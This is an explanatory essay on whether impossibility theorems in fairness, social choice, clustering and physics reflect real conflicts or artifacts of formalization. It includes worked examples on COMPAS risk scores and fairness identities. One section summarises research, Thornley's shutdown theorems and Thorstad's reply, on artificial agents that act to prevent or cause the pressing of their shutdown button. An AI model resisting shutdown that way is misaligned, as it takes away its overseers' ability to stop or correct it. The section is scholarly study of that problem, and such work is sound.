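# Impossibility theorems in fairness and AI alignment: real conflicts or products of the formal model?

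## What an impossibility theorem proves

An impossibility theorem, or no-go theorem as physicists call it, is a proof that a stated set of requirements cannot all hold together. The classic example is the nineteenth-century proof that no method using only a straightedge and a compass can divide every angle into three equal parts, a method the ancient Greeks had sought. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published an impossibility theorem about collective decisions that set the agenda for the field that studies them. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty results that bear on AI. It classes Arrow's theorem as a trade-off, along with a theorem about fair predictions and theorems about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want). It also notes that some results on the list are very specific or rest on hidden assumptions.

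An impossibility theorem derives a contradiction from a list of premises. If the derivation is correct, the premises cannot all be true, but the proof does not show which to reject. This limit matters because people draw large conclusions from these proofs, such as that no risk score can be fair, that a capable machine will resist shutdown, or that there is no such thing as the will of the people.

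A small invented case shows how much this leaves open. Two flatmates want a rota for the washing-up, and they agree on three things:

1. Someone washes up on each of the seven nights of the week.
2. Only one person washes up on any given night.
3. The two flatmates wash up on equally many nights in a week.

Seven is odd, so it seems that no rota will work. There are several different kinds of ways out, though. The philosopher of science Radin Dardashti sorts them in *No-Go Theorems* (2021) by dividing what goes into such a theorem into five parts: a goal, the substantive assumptions (for Dardashti, physical ones), the mathematical structure that represents them, the framework in which the problem is posed, and background assumptions that the derivation doesn't use but that the result may conflict with.

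| Part | In the rota | What it means to deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An equal split of the washing-up | Accept that no fair rota exists |
| Substantive assumptions | Someone washes up every night; one person per night | Change the facts: leave Sunday's plates, or do them together |
| Mathematical structure | A share is a whole number of nights in one week | Represent the same idea differently: count over a fortnight, seven nights each |
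| Framework | A problem about one chore | Pose the problem elsewhere: divide all the housework at once |
| Background assumptions | The flatmates cannot afford a cleaner | Give up something outside the list: pay somebody for Sundays |

The last row shows a gap in the toy proof. If a cleaner works Sundays and each flatmate takes three nights, all three lines hold, so they don't contradict one another. The contradiction depends on an unstated fourth premise.

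Dardashti's main historical example also depends on an unstated premise. In the 1960s particle physicists wanted to combine two kinds of symmetry. External symmetries concern space and time. For example, the laws of physics stay the same if the whole experiment moves a metre to the left. Internal symmetries relate kinds of particle to each other, such as protons to neutrons. A theory that mixed the two might have explained why protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five stated conditions, the two can be combined only without mixing, and work on the project largely stopped. But the proof also relied on Lie algebras, the usual mathematics for continuous symmetries, and the five conditions did not include this choice. In the early 1970s three groups working on other problems used a more general structure, graded Lie algebras,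 which mathematicians had had since the 1950s. Their first papers did not cite Coleman and Mandula, but the result was the mixture that the theorem had seemed to rule out, now known as supersymmetry.

Dardashti concludes from cases like this that no-go theorems are "at first" best understood as go theorems. They show which ways of reaching the goal might still be open. The case for impossibility grows stronger only later, if people try those ways and run into new contradictions or unacceptable consequences.

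This is persuasive as a warning against stopping too early, but it is a weaker guide to how often no-go theorems are overturned, because the examples Dardashti collects are ones where somebody found a way round. Some no-go theorems have held up. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch 2023), which shares much of Dardashti's outlook, contrasts Haag's theorem with Bell's theorem in quantum physics. Physicists generally agree that Bell's theorem undercuts any theory in which hidden facts fix the results of measurements and no influence travels faster than light, apart from one exotic exception.

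### The three theorems

The large conclusions about fairness, shutdown and the will of the people rest mainly on three pieces of mathematics.

The fairness theorem concerns risk scores, which estimate the probability that a person will have some outcome, such as a new arrest or a disease. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score cannot generally meet two conditions at once. The first is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group go on to have the outcome. The second is that people with the same outcome have the same average score in each group. Both can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of people in each group have the outcome.

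In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three linked theorems about artificial agents that act as if they had preferences. Under conditions that look harmless, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause that. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences, and the more patient they are, the more they will sacrifice to control the button.

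Arrow's theorem is about combining many people's rankings of options into one group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that with more than two options, no procedure can do all of the following: handle every possible combination of individual rankings, always produce a ranking without cycles, respect unanimous preferences, avoid a dictator, and rank any two options only by how individuals rank those two. The theorem matters for AI because developers train models on comparisons made by many people, who disagree.

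These proofs concern mathematical objects: numbers attached to bins of people, a preference relation over probability distributions, and a function from lists of rankings to a ranking. A formalization connects these objects to fairness, safety or democracy by translating the informal idea into exact mathematical conditions. The theorem might therefore be a discovery about fairness, shutdown or collective choice, or only about one way of formalizing them.

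A conflict is an artifact if it comes from the chosen formalization and disappears when the same idea is put in another adequate form. The rota conflict is an artifact because the flatmates wanted an equal split, and "equally many nights in a fortnight" expresses that as well as "equally many nights in a week". A conflict is real if it remains under every adequate formalization of the requirements. Suppose one flatmate refuses ever to wash up, both insist on equal shares of the washing-up, and the plates have to be clean every morning with no outside help. These requirements conflict whether the flatmates count nights, plates or minutes, and whether they count over a week or a year.

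Much depends on the word "adequate". Dividing all the housework would also solve the problem for the second pair of flatmates, if the one who refuses to wash up does more of the cleaning. This could defensibly be called either a better form of the same idea of an equal split or a different idea. Disputes about the serious theorems often depend on a question like this.

Dardashti was writing about physics, where experiments can support a premise such as the conservation of energy, but no experiment will show that fairness includes calibration. Arrow described the conditions of his theorem as "value judgments", and denying one means revising a judgment about what matters. Premises in ethics and politics are therefore easier to question than those in physics, but it is also harder to know when one was right to give a premise up.

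### How people read them

Some take the conflicts to be real. The political scientist William Riker made the boldest claim in 1982, when he took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. Kleinberg and colleagues are more careful. They describe "unavoidable trade-offs" between definitions of fairness and don't recommend which to favour, but they hold that the trade-offs arise in any context, whether a judge or an algorithm does the scoring. Their second theorem supports this by showing that a score can meet all the conditions approximately only where prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Someone on this side can argue that a conflict caused only by the wording of the conditions should disappear when they are loosened slightly, and this one does not. Doubters would then have to produce another formalization and show that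 it still captures what people wanted.

The point about loosening is weaker than it seems. The rota conflict also survives loosening, since the two flatmates' totals must differ by at least one night every week, yet counting by the fortnight removes it completely. An approximate theorem rules out escapes close to the original definitions, but a quite different definition might work. The demand on the doubter still seems fair, because "it is only a model" applies to every theorem used outside mathematics and so is not an objection by itself.

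The better sceptics therefore identify a specific difference between the model and what it represents. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) does not challenge the proof of Thornley's first theorem or most of its conditions, but objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about human preferences would also care whether it had complied. Thorstad argues that further assumptions are needed to get from the theorem to a machine that resists shutdown on the way to a catastrophe, and that nobody has yet stated them precisely and defended them. Thornley is less hopeful, arguing that people have so far found it difficult to create agents that always do what humans want, so it makes sense to look for safety that does not depend on it.

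Arrow's critics similarly argue that nobody can reasonably require all of his conditions at once, so the theorem identifies no important limit on social decisions. The corresponding argument about risk scores is that one of the two criteria is a poor formalization of fairness.

A third group thinks "real or artifact?" is the wrong question to ask first and treats a theorem mainly as a list of routes to try. *No-Go Theorems* (2013), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog that shares Dardashti's title, compares one such result to a yellow light rather than a red one. Freeborn and colleagues compare the premises to dials on a combination lock, with the theorem establishing only that the chosen combination does not open it.

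Freeborn and colleagues' test case is the US Forest Service, which in the mid-1990s had to plan land use in part of the Shoshone National Forest around a proposed oil and gas lease. Stakeholders ranked the plans differently, so Arrow's theorem seemed to rule out a fair decision. The Forest Service kept consulting people anyway, and Freeborn and colleagues report that its plans became more sustainable as a result. They give two reasons to explain how this was possible. First, the legally required environmental assessment put the plans in a natural order, so some combinations of rankings were not realistic. Second, the agency only needed a plan that stakeholders would see as fair and leave unchallenged, not the kind of procedure Arrow's theorem forbids, which turns any set of rankings into a group ranking.

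Much recent work on Arrow is constructive in this way. *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) attributes the pessimistic interpretation to a working assumption that the condition about ranking two options in isolation is reasonable and virtually inescapable. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) concedes that a mathematical result can't be escaped, but argues for weakening the conditions while keeping much of their spirit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most theorists have now moved beyond the negative interpretations.

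*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on trustworthy AI, goes furthest, turning each of its sixteen formal results into an engineering rule. For instance, a result about preference data becomes an instruction to measure the quality of the people who supply the data. According to the thesis, impossibility results would count against this approach if their only practical lesson were to avoid the problem entirely. That test is easy to pass, since dropping any premise of any theorem yields an instruction of some kind.

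The main weakness of the constructive view is that it is just as easy to find a route around any impossibility theorem. For example, putting a single mark on the ruler makes it possible to trisect any angle. That is enough for a carpenter, but it doesn't help someone who cares about straightedge and compass for their own sake. Whether a route counts as a solution depends on what the person wanted, so each proposed route raises the question about adequate formalizations again.

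Thornley takes the constructive view of the shutdown theorems but thinks the difficulty is real. We can be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone only if we are sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. It is therefore sensible to check, for each condition, whether anybody could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable, meaning that it shuts down when its operators want it to. A first pass in 2024 found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes. Thornley (2025) also proposes looking for a set of conditions that entails that an agent is shutdownable. Such a set might exist, since small sets of simple conditions can have surprising consequences.

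## How to tell an artifact from a real conflict

Mathematicians and physicists have argued, sometimes for decades, about whether an impossibility theorem reflects its subject or only the way it was formalized. Moral disagreement doesn't get in the way of these longer arguments. The arguments suggest four tests, which are this reference's own summary, not an established method.

1. Restatement: express the requirements with a different mathematical object and see whether the conflict survives.
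2. Loosening: relax the requirements a little and see whether the conflict shrinks smoothly or vanishes at once.
3. Premises: take each premise separately and check that it says something we want.
4. Same question: check whether the proposed escape answers the original question or replaces it.

### Kleinberg's clustering theorem

Clustering means sorting items into groups so that similar items end up together, as when a music service groups songs. There are many methods and no agreed definition of a cluster. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, looked for properties that any method should have. (This is the same Kleinberg who later co-wrote the theorem about risk scores.)

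A clustering function takes a distance for each pair of items and returns a partition, which puts every item in exactly one group. Kleinberg proposed three properties:

- Scale-invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number does not change the partition, so it makes no difference whether somebody measures in miles or kilometres.
- Richness: for every possible partition, there are some distances for which the function returns it.
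- Consistency: if items in the same group move closer together, and items in different groups move further apart, the partition stays the same.

No clustering function can satisfy scale-invariance, richness and consistency together. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) points out that with two items, scale-invariance and richness already conflict. Two items have only one distance between them, and every possible distance is a multiple of every other, so scale-invariance requires the function to always give the same answer. But richness requires it to put the items together for some distances and apart for others.

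An example with four songs shows how the general proof works. Suppose somebody rates how different each pair of songs sounds. By richness, some ratings make the function put all four songs in one group, say when all six ratings are 5. Other ratings make it return two pairs, say when the rating is 1 within each pair and 10 between songs from different pairs. Dividing this second set of ratings by 10 gives 0.1 and 1, and by scale-invariance the function still returns two pairs. But every rating is now lower than in the first set, so by consistency the function must put all four songs in one group, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for other numbers, because one can always shrink the second set until its largest rating is below the smallest in the first.

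### The reply from Ackerman and Ben-David

Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, argued that the impossibility is largely "an artifact of the specific formalism". They changed the mathematical object. Instead of a function that returns a partition, they considered a quality measure, which takes the distances and a proposed partition and returns a score for how good that partition is. Kleinberg's properties then become:

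- Rescaling all the distances leaves the score alone.
- Tightening the groups and moving them apart never makes that partition's score worse.
- Every partition gets the best score for some distances, leaving aside the two trivial ones (all items together, and every item alone).

One example is enough to prove that these are compatible. Ackerman and Ben-David's "weakest link" measure is the largest jump needed in any group to get from one item to another, going through other members of the group on the way, divided by the shortest distance between items in different groups. Lower scores are better, and the two pairs of songs score 1/10. Rescaling changes both distances in the same proportion, so the score stays the same. Tightening the groups can only lower the numerator and moving them apart can only raise the denominator, so neither change can make the score worse.

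So the conflict disappears when the problem is restated in terms of scoring partitions. But someone with a collection of songs usually wants groups, not a score. The obvious way to get groups is to pick the best-scoring partition, with some way of settling ties. A rule that does this is again a clustering function, so Kleinberg's theorem applies to it.

Leaving out the two trivial partitions, as Ackerman and Ben-David's richness does, does little to remove the conflict. Kleinberg also proved that a scale-invariant and consistent function can never return both a partition and a finer version of it, made by splitting some of its groups. With four songs, "two pairs" and "one pair and two single songs" are both non-trivial, and the second is a finer version of the first. A best-scoring rule can return both, so it must violate consistency as Kleinberg defined it.

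As an example, Ackerman and Ben-David draw points that fall into six good groups, then tighten those groups and move them apart so that they form three very clear groups. The six-group partition is no worse than before, but the three-group partition is now better. Kleinberg's consistency axiom forbids switching to it. Their own version of consistency allows the switch, and they acknowledge that it is weaker than Kleinberg's.

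This suggests that switching from clustering functions to quality measures mattered less than it seems to have. Dropping the requirement that the winning partition stay the winner is mainly what avoids the impossibility, and one could drop it without using quality measures. Kleinberg's consistency axiom requires more than the plausible idea that stronger evidence for a grouping shouldn't count against it. It also rules out the possibility that the same change provides even stronger evidence for a different grouping, and it is hard to see why anyone would want that. So Ackerman and Ben-David seem right that the theorem owes a lot to its formalization, though mainly because this one premise is stronger than people intended. Anyone who does want the final partition to stay fixed still faces a conflict, which no quality measure will remove.

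### Loosening the properties, and changing the output

Kleinberg also tried a weaker form of consistency, under which the function may split groups further when they are tightened but may not change them in any other way. According to *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022), no function combines even this weaker form with scale-invariance and richness. Such functions do exist if richness no longer has to cover the partition that puts each item in its own group. For ten items, this means dropping only one of the 115,975 possible partitions from the requirement.

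The partition that puts every item alone matters because of the four-song argument in reverse. If the function ever produces this partition, one can stretch any other set of distances until they are all larger than the ones that produced it. The function would then have to put every item alone there too, so it would always give the same answer. A conflict that depends on such a marginal case is probably an artifact. The evidence is mixed, though, because the argument had already weakened the consistency condition to get this far, and *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* rejects the weaker condition because it misrepresents what a cluster is.

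A more recent restatement, *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026), keeps distances as the input but lets the method return a hierarchy, with groups nested inside larger groups. It starts from the same weakness in consistency. Tightening one group can create two much tighter groups inside it, and a consistent function that returns a single partition has to ignore them. A hierarchy can contain the large group and both small ones. Kuroda and colleagues translated the three properties to hierarchies, added a fourth (relabelling the items makes no difference), and proved that infinitely many methods have all four. One of them is a version of single linkage, a standard method that keeps joining the closest groups. The corresponding versions of five other standard methods do not have all four.

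Part of this success is automatic, because every hierarchy contains the group of all the items and each item on its own, which are the two partitions that cause the most trouble. But Kuroda and colleagues show that each method must also include every group whose members are close enough to each other compared with their distance from everything else, where "close enough" depends on the method.

The conflict comes back when somebody needs a single partition. Kuroda and colleagues acknowledge that any rule for cutting a hierarchy into one partition is a clustering function, so it cannot have all three of Kleinberg's properties. Whether their approach avoids the theorem depends on what the clustering is for. A listener exploring a music collection may be better off with a hierarchy, but a shop that has to send each customer exactly one of several catalogues still needs a partition.

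Kuroda and colleagues also describe avoiding the impossibility by letting the user specify the number of groups. No partition into five groups is a finer version of another partition into five groups, so the obstacle from Kleinberg's proof doesn't arise. This is a good solution for someone who already knows the number, but users often want to find it out, and specifying it in advance changes their problem.

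### Hidden variables in quantum physics

Quantum mechanics generally gives only probabilities for the results of measurements. A hidden-variable theory adds facts that settle each result in advance, just as the exact force of a toss settles how a coin lands. Several people have offered proofs that no such theory is possible.

One of the simplest impossibility arguments came from the mathematician Edmund Whittaker in 1943. A polarized photon passes through a polarizing filter with a probability that depends on the angle between the two, 75% at 30 degrees and 25% at 60 degrees. Suppose each photon carries a hidden mark, "pass" or "stop". If the filter is at 30 degrees, 75% of the photons must be marked "pass". But if somebody turned the filter to 60 degrees while the photons were in flight, the marks would stay the same and 75% would still pass, when only 25% should. Whittaker concluded that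 no hidden variable could explain the results.

*Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944–45 debate* (Del Santo, 2026) publishes a draft reply in which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote that the absurdity was "visibly produced by the simplifying assumption of two discrete parameter values only". His model instead gives each photon a hidden number, with the numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. A photon passes the filter if its number is at least the square of the sine of the angle. The threshold is 0.25 at 30 degrees, so 75% of photons pass, and 0.75 at 60 degrees, so 25% pass. Another rule then resets each photon's number so that the model still works if there is a second filter.

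This is a very clear example of an artifact. A hidden number is as much a hidden variable as a hidden mark is, so the restatement doesn't affect Whittaker's question. It also didn't require Schrödinger to believe in determinism. Del Santo describes the model as a proof of principle from someone who had long favoured the opposite view.

Von Neumann's more famous proof, from 1932, is harder to judge. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, trace it to four assumptions and fault one, that the average of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages even when nobody can measure the two together. Every quantum state has this property, but von Neumann also required it of the hypothetical states in which hidden variables fix every result.

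Electron spin shows how much it requires to assume that averages add in every state. In suitable units, measuring spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. To measure the sum of the vertical and horizontal spins, physicists measure the spin along the direction halfway between them and multiply by the square root of 2, which always gives about +1.41 or −1.41. Over many electrons in the same quantum state, the averages add up correctly. But in a state where hidden variables fix every result, each average is that result. The averages would then add only if +1.41 or −1.41 were the sum of two numbers that are each +1 or −1, and such a sum can only be −2, 0 or 2.

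The philosopher and mathematician Grete Hermann raised this objection to von Neumann's proof in 1935, writing that it "stands or falls with this assumption", but hardly anyone noticed. In 1963 two physicists still called von Neumann's result a "rather decisive answer", although David Bohm had published a complete hidden-variable theory in 1952. The physicist John Bell independently made Hermann's point in 1966. Averages need to add up only for the mixture of hidden states, because only the mixture has to match what experimenters see. The premise was true of everything anyone had measured, but there was no reason to require it of the individual hidden states.

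Jeffrey Bub, in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (2010), and Dennis Dieks, in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018), reject this criticism and argue that Bell misread von Neumann. They take the rule about averages to define "the sum" of quantities that nobody can measure together, so it can't be a mistaken claim. On their reading, von Neumann showed that hidden variables cannot have the same mathematical form as ordinary quantum quantities. Mermin and Schack reply that another of the four assumptions already defines such sums, so the rule about averages can be a substantive claim, and a false one. The dispute continues, and *Hidden Variables* (2024) again tries to defend von Neumann's proof.

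Mermin and Schack's reply seems convincing on the logic, but von Neumann's proof does not rule out a deterministic theory underlying quantum mechanics on either side's reading. Hermann and Bell hold that the proof has a premise that a hidden-variable theory need not meet, while Bub and Dieks hold that it is sound but answers a narrower question.

Some conflict remained without the bad premise. Bell next required averages to add only for quantities that can be measured together, and still proved an impossibility for all but the simplest quantum systems. He then questioned this theorem's premise that a measurement's result doesn't depend on what else is measured with it. So finding an unreasonable premise shows that a proof fails, but a better proof may recover part of its conclusion.

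### When nobody was looking for the way round

The Coleman–Mandula theorem, Dardashti's main example, shows why relying on the loosening test is risky. It was the last in a series of results. In 1964 William McGlinn proved that, under certain conditions, internal symmetries and the symmetries of space and time can combine only without mixing. Others soon proved this under weaker conditions. In 1965 Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh relaxed the conditions further and found that some mixtures were mathematically possible, but argued that they were physically unreasonable. Coleman and Mandula then removed another restriction, on the size of the combined symmetry, though they added physical assumptions to do so. After three years of loosening, the conflict remained, and it would have been natural to think it was real.

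Physicists got around the theorem by replacing ordinary Lie algebras, which all of this work had used, with graded ones. An ordinary Lie algebra compares two operations by subtracting the result of doing them in one order from the result of doing them in the other. A graded Lie algebra also allows the two results to be added for some operations. It can describe everything an ordinary one can, so physicists lost nothing by switching. One of the original reasons for wanting to mix spacetime and internal symmetries no longer applies, because physicists now attribute the difference in mass between protons and neutrons to the quarks inside them.

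Three groups made the switch. Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman, in Moscow, were trying to explain why the weak nuclear force treats left and right differently. Dmitry Volkov and Vladimir Akulov, in Kharkov, wanted a description of the neutrino. Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino were extending a two-dimensional model from string theory to four dimensions. According to Dardashti, all three introduced the more general algebra without explicitly realizing it. Wess and Zumino remarked only in a footnote to their second paper that their work seemed to violate theorems like Coleman and Mandula's.

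One adequate restatement of the problem without the conflict is enough to show that the conflict is an artifact. Failed attempts to find such a restatement are much weaker evidence that the conflict is real, especially if they all share an unstated assumption. Nobody can check every alternative, because, as Dardashti notes, the space of possible mathematical structures has no clear boundaries. So without a separate argument that covers every adequate formalization, calling a conflict real is partly a prediction about formalizations nobody has tried.

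## Calibration against equal error rates

Some American courts use risk scores to help decide on bail, parole or sentencing. COMPAS, a tool from Northpointe, rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score. ProPublica's article *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the software was biased against black people.

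Northpointe replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing regardless of race, because black and white defendants with high scores reoffended at about the same rate, a property known as predictive parity. Other researchers defended COMPAS on the related ground that its scores were calibrated for both races.

Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 black and white defendants. COMPAS was roughly calibrated, and it satisfied predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 or higher, where "high risk" meant a score above the cutoff. Its error rates nevertheless differed by race across the whole range of cutoffs. Some critics had argued that ProPublica's cutoff of 4 was too low, but the imbalance remained at 7. Differences in criminal record did not fully explain it. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds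 of a high-risk score were 2.6 times higher for black than for white defendants, and still 1.72 times higher after adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

So the two sides were checking different properties of the same tool. Two theorems show that it is usually impossible to build a tool with both.

### The formula behind the dispute

Suppose a test flags some people as high risk and leaves the others alone. Four numbers describe how it does in a group:

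- The base rate, p, is the share of the group that goes on to reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Predictive parity means that PPV is equal across groups.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the test fails to flag.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the test flags.

Any three of these generally fix the fourth. In a group of n people there are pn reoffenders, and the test correctly flags pn × (1 − FNR) of them. For every PPV correct flags there are (1 − PPV) wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is the number of correct ones times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)n people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

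FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova used this formula to prove the first theorem. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ.

In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 people each. Half of group A reoffends, and a fifth of group B does. In both groups, 60% of the people a test flags reoffend, and the test misses 40% of reoffenders.

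| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Reoffend, not flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Don't reoffend, flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Don't reoffend, not flagged | 300 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

The formula gives the same false positive rates: 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.4 for A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.1 for B. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and reoffenders are equally likely to go unflagged. Yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

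In the Broward County data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable at any cutoff where COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the latest figures, so many offenders never show up in such data. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates could differ more than the real ones do. The theorem holds for whatever outcome the data record, which may not be the outcome people care about.

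The error rates matter because courts might use the flags to set sentences. Suppose a judge gives flagged defendants the longest sentence the guidelines allow and everybody else the shortest. Chouldechova shows that the average sentences of non-reoffenders in the two groups then differ by the gap between the longest and shortest sentences times the gap in false positive rates. If the longest and shortest sentences are twelve months apart, non-reoffenders in group A serve 3.6 months more on average than those in group B.

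When base rates differ, a test's designer has to let at least one of PPV, the false positive rate and the false negative rate differ between groups. The designer can keep PPV and the false positive rate equal and let the test miss a larger share of reoffenders in one group. To get group A's false positive rate down to 10% with its PPV still at 60%, the test would have to miss 85% of A's reoffenders. Chouldechova estimates that, at equal PPV, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of black reoffenders to match the white false positive rate. The designer could instead let PPV differ. If the test wrongly flagged 320 non-reoffenders in group B instead of 80, both groups would have false positive and false negative rates of 40%, but only 27% of the people flagged in B would reoffend. Chouldechova suggests that giving up equal PPV may be the best choice in at least some cases.

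### The exceptions, and the theorem for scores

The two exceptions usually given to the impossibility are equal base rates and perfect prediction. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that a yes-or-no test only needs to make no false positives to meet the second exception. If PPV is 100%, the middle factor in the formula is zero, so the false positive rate is zero whatever the base rate. Suppose a test flags 300 reoffenders in group A, 120 in group B and nobody else, and misses 40% of reoffenders in each group. The test is far from perfect, but its PPV, FNR and FPR are the same in both groups.

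This loophole exists because predictive parity applies only to flagged people. Among unflagged people, 200 of 700 in group A reoffend (29%), compared with 80 of 880 in group B (9%), so a "low risk" label corresponds to a different chance of reoffending in each group.

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem about scores closes the loophole because it requires calibration at every score and equal average scores across groups for people with the same outcome.

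The proof is short. If a score is calibrated in a group, the scores in that group add up to the number of reoffenders in it, because ten people with a score of 0.3 contribute 3 to the total and three of them reoffend. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of non-reoffenders. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to:

x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The first factor is the same as in Chouldechova's formula. If two groups have different base rates, they can have the same x and y only if 1 − y is zero. Then all reoffenders score 1 and all non-reoffenders score 0, which is perfect prediction.

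Very little in this argument depends on how the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues let the method use any data at all, including data that reveal a person's group, and they let it randomise. So a better algorithm is no way out unless it predicts perfectly. The theorem does assume that the outcome is yes-or-no and that all the conditions apply to one and the same score, and it demands exact equality. (It also assumes that fairness requires all the conditions, which is a moral question and a separate one.)

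### An accounting identity

Both theorems show only that the unfairness can't be zero. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) work out how much there has to be. They assume only that the score is globally calibrated, meaning that when the groups are pooled, a fraction s of the people with score s has the outcome. This is weaker than calibration within groups, because miscalibration in one group can offset miscalibration in the other.

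For a yes-or-no outcome their identity is:

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × gap in group share

Going through the terms:

- Mean squared error measures inaccuracy. For each person, take the difference between the score and what happened (1 for the outcome, 0 for no outcome) and square it, then average over everybody.
- The gap in group share is group A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it.
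- Imbalance compares people with the same outcome. Among reoffenders, take the average score in A minus the average score in B, and do the same among non-reoffenders. Each difference gets a weight, and imbalance is the weighted sum.
- Miscalibration compares people with the same score. At each score, take the share of A that has the outcome minus the share of B that does, and again add these up with weights.

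The weight of a class or score is the fraction of the population in it, multiplied by A's share and by B's share of the people in it. Differences therefore count most where there are many people and both groups are well represented. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

The proof treats the association between group and outcome as a fixed fact about the population. An imperfect calibrated score varies less than the outcomes do, so it can't reflect all of this association by tracking outcomes alone. The rest must appear as a difference between groups, either in the scores of people with the same outcome or in the outcomes of people with the same score.

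The two invented groups can be used to check the identity. Everyone with a flag gets a score of 0.6, since 60% of them reoffend in both groups. People without a flag get 0.4 in group A and 0.1 in group B, their actual rates of reoffending. This score is calibrated within each group, so miscalibration is zero and imbalance must account for the whole budget. The mean squared error is 0.18. Group A has 500 of the 700 reoffenders (71.4%) and 500 of the 1,300 non-reoffenders (38.5%), a gap of 0.330. The budget is the product of the error and the gap, 0.0593.

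On the other side, reoffenders have an average score of 0.52 in A and 0.40 in B, a gap of 0.12 with a weight of 0.0714. Non-reoffenders average 0.48 in A and 0.15 in B, a gap of 0.33 with a weight of 0.1538. The products are 0.0086 and 0.0508, which add up to 0.0593 before rounding.

Now suppose that instead of separate low scores for each group, everyone without a flag gets a score of 0.215, the reoffense rate among unflagged people in both groups combined. The gap between the groups' reoffenders disappears, and the gap between their non-reoffenders falls from 0.33 to 0.12. But the score is no longer calibrated within groups, because 40% of the people who score 0.215 in group A reoffend, compared with 10% in group B.

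| | Low scores of 0.4 and 0.1 | One low score of 0.215 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.180 | 0.194 |
| Total budget | 0.0593 | 0.0639 |
| Part from miscalibration | 0 | 0.0462 |
| Part from imbalance | 0.0593 | 0.0178 |

The last column is off by 0.0001 because of rounding. Most of the unfairness has moved from one column to another, and the total has gone up because the new score is less accurate.

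Elzayn and Goldin's main practical point is that a change that doesn't affect accuracy can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, while a change that reduces accuracy increases total unfairness. For scores of this kind, more accuracy means less unfairness overall, even if a particular kind gets worse, so the trade-off people often describe between accuracy and fairness does not apply to the total.

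They acknowledge that the identity adds up signed differences, so a gap that favours group A can cancel one that favours group B. A small budget therefore allows large gaps in opposite directions, and few people would consider those gaps fair just because they cancel.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on four standard datasets: COMPAS, US census incomes, German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. They trained four kinds of model on more and more of the available features, and total unfairness fell along with the error, close to the predicted line. This agreement is reassuring about the estimates but is a weak test of the identity, which is a theorem and must hold apart from sampling and rounding errors.

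In their second, more informative experiment, they tested methods from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, along with their own model, which penalises imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other and to lose accuracy, which raised total unfairness. On COMPAS, reducing the gap between black and white reoffenders shifted the gap between black and white non-reoffenders so far that it reversed direction. So existing methods mostly shift unfairness from one kind to the other, as one would expect if the conflict is real for scores of this kind.

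### When the outcome is not yes or no

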